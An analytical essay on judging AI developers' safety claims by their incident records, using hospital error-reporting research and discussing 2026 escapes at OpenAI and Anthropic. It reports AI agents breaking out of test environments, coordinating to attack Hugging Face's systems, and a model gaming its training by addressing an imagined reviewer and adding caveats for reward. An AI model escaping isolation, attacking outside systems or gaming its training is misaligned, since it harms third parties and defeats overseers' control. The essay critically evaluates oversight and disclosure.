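Imagine two AI companies. The first has 10 escapes in a year, detects 90% of them and reports nine. The second has 40 escapes, detects 10% and reports four. Ranking them by reported escapes would make the first company look more than twice as dangerous, although the second had four times as many.

For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors on eight units in two hospitals, expecting well-led teams to make fewer of them. Over six months, investigators searched patients' charts for errors and collected reports from staff, while Edmondson surveyed the teams about their managers and working relationships. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. Contrary to her expectation, the units with more detected errors tended to have better managers and working relationships.

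A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses discussed mistakes openly on some units and feared punishment on others. The open units generally had more detected errors. Eight units are too few to prove that openness explains the whole difference, and some of those teams may really have made more mistakes. But no one could have told from the counts alone whether a unit made more mistakes or was more open about them.

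A much larger study reached a similar conclusion. Howell and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analyzed 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals over a decade. About 70% of the incidents caused no harm, and 0.9% caused severe harm or death. Hospitals' reporting rates had no significant association with death rates or patient satisfaction, but hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims per bed. Staff reported somewhat more where they believed their reports would stay confidential and where managers told them what had happened as a result, though these correlations were weak.

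A long list of incidents doesn't show that a developer has good character, because the developer may simply have had many incidents.

Companies that run more dangerous tests also have more opportunities for accidents. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first among developers for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations. That month, one of those evaluations led to the Hugging Face breach. The broader testing can count in favour of OpenAI's effort to learn what its models can do, while the breach can count against its containment. A developer that never tests its models' hacking skills avoids this kind of accident but knows less about the models it sells.

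Analysts need to know each company's detection rate to compare companies fairly. Independent testers could stage harmless escapes at each company and count how many its monitors caught. If the monitors caught 18 of 20 at the first company and two of 20 at the second, analysts could divide the reported numbers, nine and four, by 0.9 and 0.1 to estimate the true totals as 10 and 40. With only 20 trials, these estimates would still be very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the second company's detection rate runs from about 1% to 32%, so its four reported escapes could mean 13 real ones or more than 300. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test its security controls regularly. If it published the results, including the misses, outsiders would learn more than they would from a list of incidents.

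### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's best-known safety policy before the breach was its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the company promised to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it released a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking. It promised such safeguards during development only for models at the next level, "Critical". It defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

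The breach did far less damage than that, so it could not refute the promise by itself. Near misses can almost never refute a claim about damage on that scale, which is why Ortega's narrower supporting claims are useful.

Under the framework, a model could reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets after receiving only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The incident does not match the framework's description exactly, because hundreds of agents worked together and the framework describes a single model. But it is close enough that OpenAI's classification of its research model, and the date of that classification, would be important evidence, because the promise covered the tests if the model was Critical.

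The framework listed network segmentation and isolated workloads among several overlapping layers of security. If OpenAI was relying on such layers during its tests, they did not keep agents offline, because agents got online in May and again in July through a store that many runs shared. A section heading in OpenAI's August report still states that hacking evaluations "were conducted in a secure environment", which the report's own list of events contradicts.

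The breach does less to discredit OpenAI's claims about monitoring, mainly because those claims were narrow. The agents misbehaved in tests, which OpenAI had not promised to monitor, so the breach is no evidence against its monitoring of coding models. It does show that anyone who had assumed the monitoring extended to tests was wrong.

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for emergencies. It is now adding rules about which warnings staff must pass on, which teams must take part and who can decide to pause a test. These additions suggest that the old plan left some of this unclear for cases of a misbehaving model, which may help explain why staff let the June run continue. After OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, it blocked the benchmark on 20 July and, five days later, stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

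### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic made its most specific claim about isolation to its own models, when it told them in their instructions that they had no internet access. That claim was false in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

Anthropic's public commitments were harder to contradict. On 28 July 2026, two days before that disclosure, its *voluntary commitments* page listed tests for problems such as deception, evaluations by outside organisations, and consultations with experts "to ensure our risk identification processes are robust". Anthropic had been testing its models with outside partners, and the incidents happened during those tests. Before concluding that the incidents contradicted the commitments, an analyst would have to decide what "robust" rules out.

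In April, Anthropic published a description of how it monitored its internal coding agents. As with OpenAI's claims about monitoring, the incidents don't contradict this description because they happened elsewhere. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but its software had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

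Anthropic has a better record of acting on warnings it noticed. In February 2026, staff saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks with no reviewer, and had added many caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

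These decisions slowed Anthropic down, so they are better evidence than a promise. However, none of them required the company to give up a major release, and a developer willing to lose three days of training may not be willing to lose six months.

### Honest mistakes and hollow claims

Whether a contradicted claim was also hollow depends on what the company knew, how it responded and whether the failure happened again.

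A small reporting error at OpenAI looks like an honest mistake. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but six days later the company shut down another copy it had missed. OpenAI had made a serious effort to find every copy, kept looking after the report, and published the correction.

OpenAI's isolation of its tests is harder to defend. The company could reasonably have been surprised when agents first got online in May. But staff noticed signs of the problem that month and again in June, so any later assurance that the tests were isolated would have been unfounded, even if the executive who gave it believed it. A large company's safety claims depend on bad news reaching the people who make them, so an executive's ignorance of the problem would be part of the failure.

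The flaw that agents used in July had been unknown, but this only partly excuses the developer, because the flaw was in the same store as before. This judgement could change if internal documents showed that someone had given a warning in May and received a good reason for waiting.

OpenAI's staff did too little about the warnings they had. Anthropic's staff had no warnings because they had not tested the connection before telling a model that it had no internet access. Their claim was therefore unsupported, even in tests where the connection happened to be closed.

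Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other, so the mistake was honest, but that does not excuse the missing check. The same fault recurred between January and July, but nobody at Anthropic had noticed the earlier cases, so the recurrence is weaker evidence of indifference than OpenAI's repeated failures.

Some organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic has now asked all of them to verify before each evaluation that the test environment is isolated from the internet. Outsiders can therefore check whether another Claude model gets online through a connection that nobody tested. If that happens in 2027, Anthropic will not be able to explain it as a misunderstanding.

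### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

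The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The statement does not mention any incident. One signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, but the agents that broke into that company were OpenAI's.

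Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the organisers' more specific charge that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what other companies did. The policy sets out when Anthropic will slow down or strengthen its safeguards.

The case therefore rests on Anthropic's commitments and conduct, which are relevant to whether it would act on a warning but not to whether its tests were sealed. The commitments are also better described as "withdrawn" than "broken". Anthropic would have broken them if it had reached a point at which it had promised to pause and then carried on, but the organisers do not allege this.

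The signatories' complaint that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges also seems unfair. Mowshowitz severely criticizes the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but says it states more explicitly than before that Anthropic will keep pace with its rivals, even if that means releasing an unsafe model. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. Mowshowitz reads the policy as now committing Anthropic to hold back only while it is in the lead.

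Anthropic's argument may be correct, but the company could have made it before promising to pause. Outsiders who relied on the promise have learned that the company could drop it as competition grew, and they have good reason to trust its next promise less.

Concluding from this that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" requires a much larger inference. The signatories do not define "safe" or say what record would prove them wrong. They accept that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This is a reasonable argument that Anthropic fails to live up to its image, but it does not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI. Incident counts could not settle that either.

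After the share sale, a spokesperson responded to Anthropic's critics by saying that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). This general answer does not address the withdrawn commitments. Anthropic had given a better answer in August, when it called for the whole industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". That position is at least consistent with its view that pausing alone could backfire. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it did not hide the danger from them.

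### How companies could game the test

If the public or regulators start judging developers by their claims and incidents, companies will have reasons to manipulate both, most easily by making vaguer claims. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". An escape by one of Anthropic's models could not contradict that claim, because every other developer's safeguards might be weaker. A regulator could prevent this by writing the claims itself, with time limits and rates, and requiring each developer to say whether it meets them.

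Companies can also report fewer failures by defining failure more narrowly. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its isolated environment to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. The total is zero if only breaches count, but under Ortega's definition each mistake would be an incident if it weakened a claim that the environment was secure. Anthropic published enough for readers to apply either definition, but another company might have reported only that it found no breaches.

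OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But all three were present before the July test began.

Keeping fewer logs is harder to detect, because it shortens the list of incidents and leaves investigators less to search later. The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof. If it claims to monitor every test, a test without logs should count against that claim, just as missing records counted against the FAA's helicopter chart reviews.

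A developer can use disclosure of its own incidents as advertising. Anthropic ended its July account of its incidents by comparing them favourably with OpenAI's breach. It said that it had found them in "a proactive review" and that its models had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. But the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and an open connection reflects worse on a company's isolation of its models than an unknown flaw does.

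A month later, Anthropic withdrew the suggestion that had made it look best, that the incidents were mainly operational failures. Admissions like this deserve more weight than the comparison did because they go against the company's interests. Details that outsiders can check also deserve more weight, and METR can check some of them because it has access to Anthropic's transcripts.
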